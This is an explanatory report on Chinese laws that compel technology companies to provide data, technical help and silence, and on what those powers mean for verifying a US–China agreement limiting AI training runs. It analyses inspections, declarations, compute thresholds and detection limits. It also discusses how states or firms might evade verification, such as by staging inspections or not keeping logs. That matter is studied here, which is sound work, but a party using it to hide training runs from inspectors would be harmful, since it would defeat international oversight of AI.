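# Chinese state powers to compel access to technology companies, and what they mean for verifying AI agreements

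## What are the Chinese security laws, and why do they matter for AI agreements?

Since 2014 China's legislature has passed a series of security laws that allow state bodies to require organisations in China to provide data, technical help and entry to their premises. The laws most affect technology companies, which now include AI developers and the cloud providers that rent out chips to train and run AI models. Most foreign debate over the laws has been about whether a Chinese maker of phones or network equipment, such as Huawei, could refuse an intelligence officer's request to spy on customers abroad. The laws also bear on the newer question of whether China and the United States could agree to limit AI and then check each other's compliance.

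An agreement of that kind would bind states, but most of what it would limit belongs to companies. The chips are in company data centres, the logs of their activity are on company servers, and company engineers know which models they trained and how. A government that signs can keep its commitments only if it can compel its own firms to grant access and comply with the limits.

How far a government's access to companies must reach depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict one, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1. Nobody could keep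 more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each and 40% utilisation, they would take about eighteen days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. A government that signed this draft would therefore have to know about clusters that a mid-sized firm could buy out of its ordinary budget.

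Outsiders cannot do that work for it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. It also looked for the buildings that house the chips, concentrating on large and visible ones, and identified facilities holding 15% of the world total.

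### The agencies and their rules

Several Chinese bodies have legal means of gaining access to technology companies. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence ministry. Its officers can also detain suspects, so it combines roles that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI. Chinese statutes refer to the ministry and its local branches as "state security organs". "Public security organs" are the police, under the Ministry of Public Security. The police are far more numerous than state security officers, and they have more everyday contact with technology companies because their cyber units supervise network security. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator of the internet, data and public-facing AI services, and companies generally have to file with it before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

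The two ministries formally belong to the State Council, China's cabinet, but Communist Party commissions set their direction. Xi Jinping chairs both the Central National Security Commission, which the Party created in 2013, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A third commission, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, oversees the police, state security, the prosecutors and the courts. Party and state overlap most at the Cyberspace Administration, which is the same organisation as the cyberspace commission's office, under a second name.

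The rules these bodies work under differ in legal rank, which matters when someone claims that "Chinese law" requires something. Statutes rank just below the constitution and are passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. All the laws in the table below are statutes. Next come the State Council's administrative regulations, such as the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025. Ministry rules rank below those. They include the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration jointly with six other bodies. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry rule may not add to anyone's duties without a basis in a statute or State Council measure. Notices, technical standards and guidance rank lowest but contain much of the working detail.

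Party documents are not part of this legal hierarchy, but officials normally treat an instruction from a Party commission as binding whatever its legal form. The Party publishes only some of these documents, so a foreign negotiator can read the statutes, regulations and ministry rules and still not know every instruction a Chinese official is following.

### The laws since 2014

| In force | Law | Subject |
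| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2014 | Counter-Espionage Law (revised version from July 2023) | Spying, and how state security organs investigate it |
| July 2015 | National Security Law | A broad definition of national security, with general duties to protect it |
| January 2016 | Counter-Terrorism Law | Terrorism, including technical help from telecoms and internet firms |
| June 2017 | Cybersecurity Law (amended and renumbered version from January 2026) | Networks, and the duties of network operators |
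| June 2017 | National Intelligence Law (amended April 2018) | Intelligence work, and the support that organisations and citizens owe it |
| January 2020 | Cryptography Law | Encryption, commercial and official |
| September 2021 | Data Security Law | Handling of data, state access to it, and its release to foreign authorities |
| November 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Personal data, including transfers abroad |
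| May 2024 | State Secrets Law (revised version) | Classification and protection of official secrets |

The Cybersecurity Law defines a "network operator" as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. This covers every AI developer and cloud provider in the country, as well as many ordinary businesses. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law set out an AI company's duties in more detail than the National Intelligence Law, which is short and general but gets most of the attention abroad.

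### How states check an agreement

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as every means that the parties to an agreement have of judging whether the others are keeping to it. It usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal report of the sites or activities that the agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through such declarations when a state joins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) then distinguishes checking whether the declared computing followed the rules from checking whether the state left any computing out. A government can declare only what it knows about, so its power to get information from companies matters even before inspections begin.

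In an on-site inspection, people from another state or an international body examine a site in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that could start immediately if governments allowed access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Some proposals add challenge inspections, in which inspectors can ask at short notice to see a place they find suspicious.

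The host state is the country where an inspection takes place. It issues the inspectors' visas and provides their escorts, and its law governs the company staff the inspectors want to question. If the site is in Shanghai, that law includes everything in the table above.

National technical means are a state's own ways of observing another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. They don't require the other state's permission, but they are fairly imprecise for monitoring AI. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only facilities drawing at least about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That is several hundred times the size of the largest cluster the strict draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Satellites also cannot show what a chip is computing, so Harack and colleagues think outside observation is of limited use for verifying rules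 about computation. They put most of their hopes in methods that need the inspected state's cooperation.

### Access, silence and control of what foreigners get

People often conflate three different powers when they discuss the Chinese laws. Suppose a data centre in Hangzhou logs every training job on its chips.

A state security officer may have the power to obtain that log from the company. People usually mean this power when they say that Chinese firms must hand over their data. A separate power lets the officer order the company and its staff to keep quiet about the request, or about anything they learned while helping. The remaining power is a blocking rule, a law against giving information to foreign authorities without the state's approval. The Data Security Law contains one. If a foreign inspector asks for the same log, such a rule may forbid the company to hand it over unless the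 state agrees.

A government can have any of these powers without the others, and none is unique to China. The FBI's national security letters, for example, combine a demand for customer records with an order not to disclose it. Each power affects a different part of a verification scheme. Access to logs determines how much the Chinese government knows about its own companies, and so how good its declaration can be. Silence orders matter most for methods that depend on people talking, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews of personnel. Baker and colleagues include both among their six layers of verification, and note that they need far less new technology than the layers built on chips and sensors. Blocking rules determine whether a company may lawfully answer an inspector.

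### Two kinds of violation

A firm-level violation is a breach by a company whose own government wants to prevent it. For example, a cloud provider might let a customer train a model above the threshold and falsify its records, because the customer pays well and the provider doesn't expect anyone to check. A state-directed violation is a breach that the government orders, joins or protects, such as a secret military training run in a data centre declared as commercial.

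A firm-level violation can become a state-directed one without any change inside the data centre. This would happen if the police discovered the cloud provider's illegal run and a ministry let it continue because the model looked useful. Local governments can also blur the distinction, since a city that has invested in a data centre may shield the operator from the central government. That is still a firm-level violation because the central government wants to stop it, even though local officials are accomplices.

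Research on AI verification has mostly addressed state-directed cheating. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to cheat come from "well-resourced state actors", and Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against a state determined to hide what it is doing. Firm-level cheating becomes relevant where a scheme relies on each country's own authorities. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, domestic law-enforcement agencies help intelligence agencies find the chips. Harack and colleagues describe "indirect" verification, in which an international body checks a country through that country's own regulators. They expect the inspected state to prefer this method because it can protect its secrets, and the inspecting state to prefer direct inspection because it gets more reliable information.

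Two competing claims follow from China's powers. The first is that they make it easy for China to bring its companies into compliance, since officials who can demand the logs, enter the data centre and require engineers to help are well placed to stop a firm that cheats. The second is that they give other countries reason to doubt what foreign inspectors are shown in China, since officials who can command a company's help and silence could use both to stage an inspection. Both could be true, because the first is about violations by firms and the second is mainly about violations directed by the state.

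### Where the US–China talks stand

No agreement with inspections is close, but the US and Chinese governments now have a formal dialogue on AI, dating from the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese government announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the US government at first issued no matching statement.

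The talks became more concrete in September. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out export controls on chips. By 24 September the two sides had held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The next day, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments' texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the Chinese one keeps the word "AI" and schedules the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November.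 Both governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the same understanding and adds that the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions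 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

At least in public, verification has come up more in discussion around these talks than in the talks themselves. The sentences on AI that the two governments published in September contain nothing about inspections, declarations or access to companies. The Asia Society lists verification among the concerns that could trouble the dialogue. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in arguing that verification is needed.

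On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers outside the official talks gave the most direct treatment so far. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out three complementary ways to check a commitment, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers describe some of the mechanisms as more mature than others, and expect that arrangements both countries could accept will require further research, testing, and work with public authorities and the industry.

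## What can the state demand from a technology company?

Several provisions of Chinese law let officials take material from a company, but no single one lets them take whatever they want. Which provision applies depends on the agency and its purpose. A detective investigating a fraud, an intelligence officer and a data regulator on a routine visit could each copy the same server log under a different law.

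| Provision | Who may ask | Purpose | Approval the text requires | Cost of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Law, Article 14 | State security organs, police intelligence units, military intelligence | Intelligence work | None stated | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
| National Intelligence Law, Article 16 | The same bodies | Intelligence work | "Approval", by an unnamed official | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
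| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police, state security organs | National security, criminal investigation | None stated | 50,000–500,000 yuan if the company persists or the case is serious |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 51 | Cyberspace Administration, other regulators | Supervision and inspection | None stated | 50,000–500,000 yuan if the company persists or the case is serious |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police, state security organs | National security, criminal investigation | "Strict" approval, by an unnamed official | 50,000–500,000 yuan from the first refusal |
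| Counter-Terrorism Law, Article 18 | Police, state security organs | Preventing and investigating terrorism | None stated | 200,000–500,000 yuan, more in serious cases |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 26 | State security organs | Counter-espionage | Head of a state security organ at city level or above | As under the Data Security Law |

The fines in the table apply to the company, but most of these laws also fine the managers responsible, usually between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each. These sums are negligible for a large technology firm. At the exchange rate of early 2026, 500,000 yuan was a little over $70,000, roughly the price of two H100 chips. Detention and criminal liability are more serious threats where a law provides for them.

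### The National Intelligence Law

Article 5 of the National Intelligence Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), gives the law's powers to state security organs, police intelligence units, and military intelligence. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, isn't on the list, so it can't use this law. JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency, updated its translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), in March 2026, and it still gives the 2018 version of the law.

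Article 2 defines intelligence work broadly enough to include supplying information for major state decisions as well as warning of threats. The interests it protects include sustainable economic and social development. Officers can therefore approach the company without suspecting it, or anyone else, of a crime.

Foreign critics usually quote Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Lawyers disagree about how much this general duty requires by itself. An officer who wanted something specific from a company would be more likely to rely on Articles 14, 16 and 17, which set out what intelligence bodies may do.

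Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", as translated by China Justice Observer (2020), a legal information site. The article doesn't define this help or require officers to get approval before asking for it. An officer could cite it to have an engineer explain how a data centre labels its training jobs, or to have the engineer work for the agency for a week.

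Article 16 is the closest the law comes to a search power. Officers who have obtained approval and shown their credentials may enter restricted premises, question people and organisations, and read or take away relevant files, materials and objects. The approval must follow "relevant state provisions", but the law doesn't specify which provisions or how senior the approving official must be. Article 16 also doesn't entitle a company to see the approval, only the officers' credentials.

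Article 17 lets intelligence officers take priority use of an organisation's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or requisition them, and set up their own workplaces and equipment there if necessary. Afterwards they have to return or restore what they used, pay for it, and compensate for any damage. The article clearly covers a floor of a data centre. It is less clear whether it covers the chips in the racks, because it doesn't mention computers and an official would have to count the chips as communications equipment.

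Some of the law's other provisions don't depend on compulsion. Article 12 lets intelligence bodies form cooperative relationships with companies and individuals and commission work from them, so a firm that helps may be doing so as a contractor. After a strict approval procedure, Article 15 allows "technical reconnaissance", meaning covert surveillance such as interception, which can reduce an agency's need to request a company's records.

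The law penalizes individuals and contains no fine for companies. Under Article 28, when someone obstructs lawful intelligence work, the intelligence body can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, or the police or a state security organ can issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, prosecutors can take over. It is debatable whether a manager who simply declines to help has obstructed intelligence work.

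The law also restricts the officers. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets and personal information, and those who do can be disciplined or prosecuted under Article 31. Article 25 provides for compensation to organisations that lose property by helping. However, the law doesn't restrict how an intelligence body uses lawfully obtained information internally.

### Technical support under the Cybersecurity Law

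State security organs do more than intelligence work, and most police officers do no intelligence work at all. For ordinary investigations, the more useful provision is Article 30 of the amended Cybersecurity Law (Article 28 before the January 2026 renumbering). It requires network operators to give police and state security organs "technical support and assistance" when these bodies are lawfully safeguarding national security or investigating crimes.

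The article doesn't require the officers to obtain approval, and it doesn't list the forms of support. A cloud provider's support would plausibly include exporting logs, restoring deleted records from backup and giving investigators a temporary account on a monitoring system. It is unclear from the text whether support also includes building something new, such as a permanent connection to the police.

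Under Article 70, a company that refuses first receives an order to correct its conduct. If it still refuses, or if the circumstances are serious (a term the article doesn't define), it pays a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the managers directly responsible pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. The article also covers companies that refuse or obstruct an official inspection.

English readers can easily miss this. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, omits Article 70 and misnumbers several of the articles after it. The provision it labels "Article 70", on credit records, is actually Article 72. JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026), in Japanese, has the complete text with the correct numbers.

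The provision on credit records matters a little because it puts violations in a company's public file. Article 73 requires officials to reduce or waive a penalty where China's general law on administrative penalties provides for leniency.

The fine for refusing the police looks low compared with others in the same law. The amendment raised the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security from 100,000 yuan to 2 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). For operators of critical information infrastructure, systems whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public, the maximum rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million. In JETRO's text, a company that fails to remove banned content can also be fined up to 10 million yuan, and regulators can close its website or revoke its business licence. Article 70, which covers refusing the police,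 does not allow a business to be suspended or its licence revoked. Legislators seem to have been much more concerned about lax security and banned content than about companies refusing the police.

Police powers over the internet may soon grow. A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law from January 2026 (NPC Observer, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, 2026) would put the Ministry of Public Security in charge of preventing cybercrime and give telecoms, financial and internet companies new duties to prevent it. The law would also make foreign firms that serve users in China liable for violations that harm Chinese interests.

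### Inspections, summonses and the limit on reuse

Regulators can supervise and inspect companies even when there is no crime or threat. Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to cooperate with lawful supervision and inspection by cyberspace and other relevant departments. The article is in the chapter on personal information and online content, and it doesn't specify what inspectors may do once they arrive.

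Article 50 of the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*, 2024) allows inspectors to demand explanations from a company and its staff, read and copy records relating to data security, test whether security measures work, and examine the equipment that processes the data. Article 19 requires providers of generative AI services to manage the security of their training data more strictly. An inspector therefore has a legal reason to ask how a developer stores its training data and who can access it.

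Officials can also summon senior executives. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law lets government departments at the provincial level or above call in a network operator's legal representative or head when they find a relatively large security risk or when an incident has occurred. The company must then make the changes they require. Article 44 of the Data Security Law has a similar provision for risky handling of data. Neither article entitles officials to a company's files, but an executive who has just been summoned will probably not want to contest a request for them.

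Chinese law limits how inspectors may use information they get this way. Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, regulators may use information obtained in cybersecurity work only for "the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity", in CSET's translation. The State Council regulations go further for data-security inspections. Inspectors may not access or collect business information unrelated to data security, and they may use what they do collect only to protect data security.

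How far Article 32 protects a company depends on the officials' purpose. It applies most clearly to the regulators, since it covers "cyberspace affairs departments and relevant departments" carrying out cybersecurity duties. The police also have such duties, so the limit should apply to an officer who checks a company's defences against hackers. It is much less clear that it applies to a detective who gets logs under Article 30 for a murder investigation, since that isn't cybersecurity work. Nor does it obviously restrict intelligence officers using the National Intelligence Law, even though the intelligence agencies are among those that worry foreigners most.

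The written remedies are also weak. If an official misuses the information, Article 75 provides for disciplinary action against the people responsible, but it doesn't require anyone to delete the information or return it to the company.

### Access to data under the Data Security Law

The Cybersecurity Law obliges companies to help the state, and the Data Security Law covers data itself. Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines "data" as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it includes server logs, training datasets, model weights and an engineer's paper notebook.

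Article 35 of China's Data Security Law applies when police or state security organs need data to safeguard national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures" and the organisations concerned "shall cooperate", according to *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project. The approval is also "strict" in the version published by the state-run newspaper China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

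Neither translation, nor the law itself, makes clear what a "strict" approval procedure involves. The procedure follows "relevant State provisions" that Article 35 doesn't name, much like the approval in the National Intelligence Law. The word "strict" suggests a more senior official or a more detailed application, but a company can't tell from the statute whether officers who come to its office have met the standard. Article 35 doesn't require them to show credentials, though other rules on police conduct may.

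Article 48 of the Data Security Law lets the authorities fine a company the first time it refuses, which is sooner than under the Cybersecurity Law. The company receives an order to correct, a warning and a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The authorities also fine the responsible managers 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is higher, at 5 million yuan, for a company that gives data to a foreign court or police force without approval and causes serious consequences.

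The state has more leverage through its power to review a company's use of data. Article 24 of the Data Security Law sets up national security reviews for data handling that may affect national security, and makes the decisions final. Under the State Council regulations, a company that fails to undergo a required review can be fined up to 10 million yuan and may also lose its business licence. A company under review has strong reasons to answer questions, even though the review isn't a demand for a particular log.

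### What the older security laws add

Both the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law let officials act to "safeguard national security", which the 2015 National Security Law defines very broadly. According to China Justice Observer's *National Security Law of China (2015)*, the term covers the safety of the regime, sovereignty and territory, as well as the people's welfare, sustainable economic development and the state's other major interests. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *全民国家安全教育法治宣传手册* (2022), a legal handbook for a public education campaign, reprints 15 statutes on national security, including those on infectious disease and wildlife protection. An official could easily fit an advanced AI model into a concept that broad.

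The National Security Law also requires citizens and organisations to report activities that endanger state security, provide evidence truthfully, and give necessary support to state security organs, the police and "relevant military organs". It has no chapter on penalties, so officials have to use one of the other statutes to punish a refusal.

The Counter-Terrorism Law has a narrower purpose and is more explicit about technology. Article 18 requires telecoms operators and internet service providers to give police and state security organs technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support for preventing and investigating terrorism. These groups almost certainly include cloud providers, but they might not include a developer that trains models on its own machines and offers no online service.

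An early draft of the law would also have required companies to file their encryption methods with the government and keep servers for Chinese users inside the country. The legislature dropped both requirements before passing the law in December 2015. Article 84 sets the fine for withholding support at 200,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases the fine starts at 500,000 yuan with no stated maximum, and police can detain the responsible managers for five to fifteen days.

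The Counter-Terrorism Law's explicit wording affects how to read "technical support" in the Cybersecurity Law. A company could argue that legislators name interfaces and decryption when they want to require them, so they left them out of Article 30 deliberately. The police could reply that the Counter-Terrorism Law lists both as examples of technical support, so the general term already includes them. The police's reading fits the language better. The company's best counter-argument is that Article 30 applies to any crime, and a minor fraud would hardly justify a burden as heavy as a permanent interface.

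The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, gives state security organs the clearest access to data of any of these statutes. Under Article 26, officers may read and take documents, data, materials and objects, and the company must cooperate. Article 25 lets them inspect electronic equipment, facilities and software. If they find a danger to national security, they can order the company to fix it, and if the danger remains, they can seal or seize the equipment.

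It is also the only one of these laws to specify who approves. Both articles require permission from the head of a state security organ at the level of a city with districts, or higher. China has about 300 such cities, so approval does not have to come from the central government. Article 26 limits officers to what their counter-espionage task requires, which is a tighter restriction than any in the National Intelligence Law. If a company refuses to provide data, Article 59 lets the state security organ that made the request impose the penalties in the Data Security Law.

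### Military networks

Civilian agencies' powers over networks mostly don't extend to the armed forces. Article 80 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Article 54 of the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The Cyberspace Administration therefore can't use its ordinary powers to inspect a military computing cluster.

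The military can get access to a technology company more easily than civilian regulators can get access to the military. Military intelligence is one of the bodies that can use the National Intelligence Law against a company, and that law gives civilian regulators no matching power over the military.

The Cybersecurity Law doesn't define a military network, so it is unclear how much of a commercial data centre would count as one if the army rented part of its capacity. The building and most of the chips would remain under the ordinary rules, but the military could treat its share as a military network and keep civilian inspectors away from it.

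Under Article 79, operators of networks that hold state secrets must follow the secrecy laws as well as the Cybersecurity Law. A company doing classified work for a civilian ministry stays within the ordinary system and takes on extra duties.

### A request for training logs

Suppose a cloud provider owns the data centre in Hangzhou and rents 2,000 AI chips there to a start-up. In June, officers from the city's state security bureau ask the provider for the cluster's logs going back to the previous October.

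Some of those logs may no longer exist. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to log their networks' operating status and any security incidents, and to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 78's definition of a network includes any system of computers that processes information under set rules, so it covers the cluster. The provider should have records from mid-December onwards, but could lawfully have deleted earlier ones.

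It's also uncertain what the surviving logs must contain. The article fairly clearly covers logins, network traffic and the status of machines. It probably also covers records of which job ran on which chips, as part of the operating status. It doesn't obviously require the provider to record how many arithmetic operations a job performed, which a limit on training runs would depend on. The compulsory six months of logs would also miss most of a slow run, since 16 H100s would need five years to reach the strict draft agreement's upper threshold.

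The officers' reason for asking determines the legal basis. If they suspect that a foreign spy is stealing the start-up's model, they can use Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law, with approval from the head of their own bureau. If they want to report to the leadership on how good the model is, there may be no spy or crime, so they would use Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law, with approval from an official the law doesn't name. They could also use Article 35 of the Data Security Law, after "strict" approval, by saying that they need the data to safeguard national security. National security has such a broad meaning that this would cover most of their possible reasons.

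None of these articles requires a judge or prosecutor to approve the request. The FBI can also issue a national security letter without a judge's approval, but US statutes limit those letters to certain kinds of customer records, while Article 35 covers any data.

The officers may not understand the files they obtain. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law lets them call on the provider's engineers to explain the format or match job numbers to customers. Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law does the same for officers working under that law.

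Under the Data Security Law, a provider that refuses faces an order to comply and a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and its responsible managers face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. Refusing technical help as well could violate the Cybersecurity Law, but China's Administrative Penalty Law forbids officials to fine a company twice for the same act. If two laws apply, officials use the one with the higher fine. These two laws set the same range for companies, so the provider would pay at most 500,000 yuan for a single refusal. If it ignored the order and refused again, officials could try to treat that as a new violation.

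Staff face more serious penalties than the company does. A manager who locked the server room could be detained for up to 15 days under Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law. Under Article 277 of the Criminal Law, deliberately obstructing police or state security officers on a national security task can bring up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious, even without violence or threats.

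A provider with something to hide might be better off if it had never kept the logs. For a first failure to keep them, Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law provides for an order to correct, a warning and an optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The lowest fine for refusing to hand over logs is 50,000 yuan, which is also the maximum for not keeping them, unless their absence caused further harm. Destroying logs after officers asked for them would be much riskier, because it could count as obstruction or destroying evidence.

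The provider can complain, but its options are limited until it has been punished. Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law gives any organisation the right to report officers who exceed or abuse their powers. Whoever receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and the article forbids retaliation. But it doesn't create an independent body to hear complaints, and the intelligence agencies themselves run one of the channels it requires. It also doesn't suspend the original request during the investigation. Article 12 of the Data Security Law gives a similar right to report violations to the department in charge.

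A provider has a clearer way to challenge a fine than a request for data. Under Article 68 of the Counter-Espionage Law, it has 60 days to ask for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision, and another 15 days after the result to sue. The article covers penalties, coercive measures and licensing decisions but doesn't mention requests for data, so a provider that thinks a request is unlawful may have to refuse it, be fined, and then dispute the request by challenging the fine. Even this option would mostly be unavailable in a criminal investigation, because Chinese courts don't hear administrative suits over acts that the Criminal Procedure Law authorises.

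The Cyberspace Administration would have a weaker claim to the same logs. If China had joined an agreement to limit training runs, the regulator might want to know whether the start-up had exceeded the limit. Its inspectors could enter under Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law and copy security records under the data regulations. But the size of a training run is not obviously a matter of cybersecurity, and Article 32 forbids inspectors to use what they find for any other purpose. To enforce the limit lawfully, the government would first need to give the regulator a new inspection power or write the limit into the cybersecurity rules.

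## Must a company obey every request from the intelligence services?

Chinese law gives a company some room to refuse an intelligence officer's request, but no dependable way to defend its refusal if the agency insists. Lawyers and governments disagree about how much room there is, mostly because they read Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, the general duty to support intelligence work, differently. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, takes the most alarmed view, treating Article 7 as an order to "all Chinese everywhere" and as the Party's announcement that it would make citizens and companies steal foreign secrets. Lawyers working for Huawei and TikTok have argued that the law compels much less, especially outside China.

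### Tanner's reading

Murray Scot Tanner, a political scientist who specialises in Chinese policing, gave an early and more careful version of the worried reading in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (2017). Tanner compared the new law with the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, which was mainly defensive and required people and organisations to prevent espionage and protect national security. The new law requires them to help Chinese agencies collect intelligence, which Tanner called a shift from "defense" to "offense".

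Tanner didn't think the National Intelligence Law's search powers were new, since the Counter-Espionage Law already let officers enter premises and examine records. He was worried about the newer law's vaguely worded duty to actively help. The law has no definition that limits what counts as "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which covers economics, technology and culture as well as defence. Tanner contrasted this with Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on US intelligence gathering, which defines its terms and restricts what agencies may collect and keep about Americans.

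Tanner also found no procedure for refusing a request. The law doesn't allow anyone to decline an officer's questions, and it doesn't let a company delay complying with a demand while disputing it. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work without distinguishing obstruction from merely failing to help. He also doubted that a foreign firm's Chinese lawyers could push back very hard, because rules issued in 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security.

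The law's text supports Tanner's points about the missing definitions and the lack of a procedure for refusing requests. The word "offense" needs qualifying, because the law covers intelligence gathering abroad but Article 7 doesn't require companies to do the gathering themselves. A firm could "support" intelligence work just by lending officers a room.

### What the drafters removed

The legislature issued a draft of the National Intelligence Law on 16 May 2017 and passed the law on 27 June, after only two rounds of discussion. Quartz's *What you need to know about China’s intelligence law* described this as relatively fast. Tanner compared the two versions and found that the drafters had removed "enterprises" and social "groups" from the list of those required to help. The final law refers to organisations, party and state organs, and citizens or individuals. It kept the ban on obstruction,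 which Jones Day's *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is On Its Way* (2017) had singled out in the draft.

Tanner took the deletion as a sign that the drafters had been forced to soften the law. That is plausible, but they may just have been removing a redundant word. The deletion doesn't show that companies are exempt, because Chinese statutes routinely use "organisation" to include companies, as the Data Security Law does. Tanner also pointed out that officers could bypass a company by approaching its staff as individuals.

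The law may have changed less than either version suggests. Quartz reported that state security officers and the political police had previously worked mostly from internal ministry documents. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice while adding significant new principles. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) calls it partly an effort to catch up with structures that other countries built decades ago. If these sources are right, officers were probably asking companies for help long before a published statute required it.

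### Daum's reply

Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and founder of the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that critics read too much into Article 7. He said the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that the law punishes only obstruction. He also stressed that people owe their support "in accordance with law", which means that limits in other statutes apply.

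Daum's point about penalties is a good one, because China's legislature says so plainly when it wants to punish a refusal. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 both impose fines on companies that refuse to help the police or state security organs. A year later the same legislature wrote only "obstruct" into the National Intelligence Law, so a lawyer has decent grounds for arguing that merely declining to help isn't an offence. The text doesn't settle the matter, though, because the agency's lawyer could answer that Article 14 lets officers require help, and that a manager who withholds the only password to a server obstructs them as effectively as one who locks the door.

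But this gap doesn't help a company much, because state security officers can demand records under the Data Security Law and technical support under the Cybersecurity Law, and refusing either demand does bring a fine. Daum's argument helps most when officers want something neither law requires, such as a job at the company as cover for one of their own.

The phrase "in accordance with law" is harder to interpret. In the Chinese text it comes directly before the verbs "support, assist and cooperate". It could mean that a company owes only the help that some other provision specifically requires, in which case Article 7 adds almost nothing. It could also mean that Article 7 itself creates a general duty to help, which the company must carry out lawfully.

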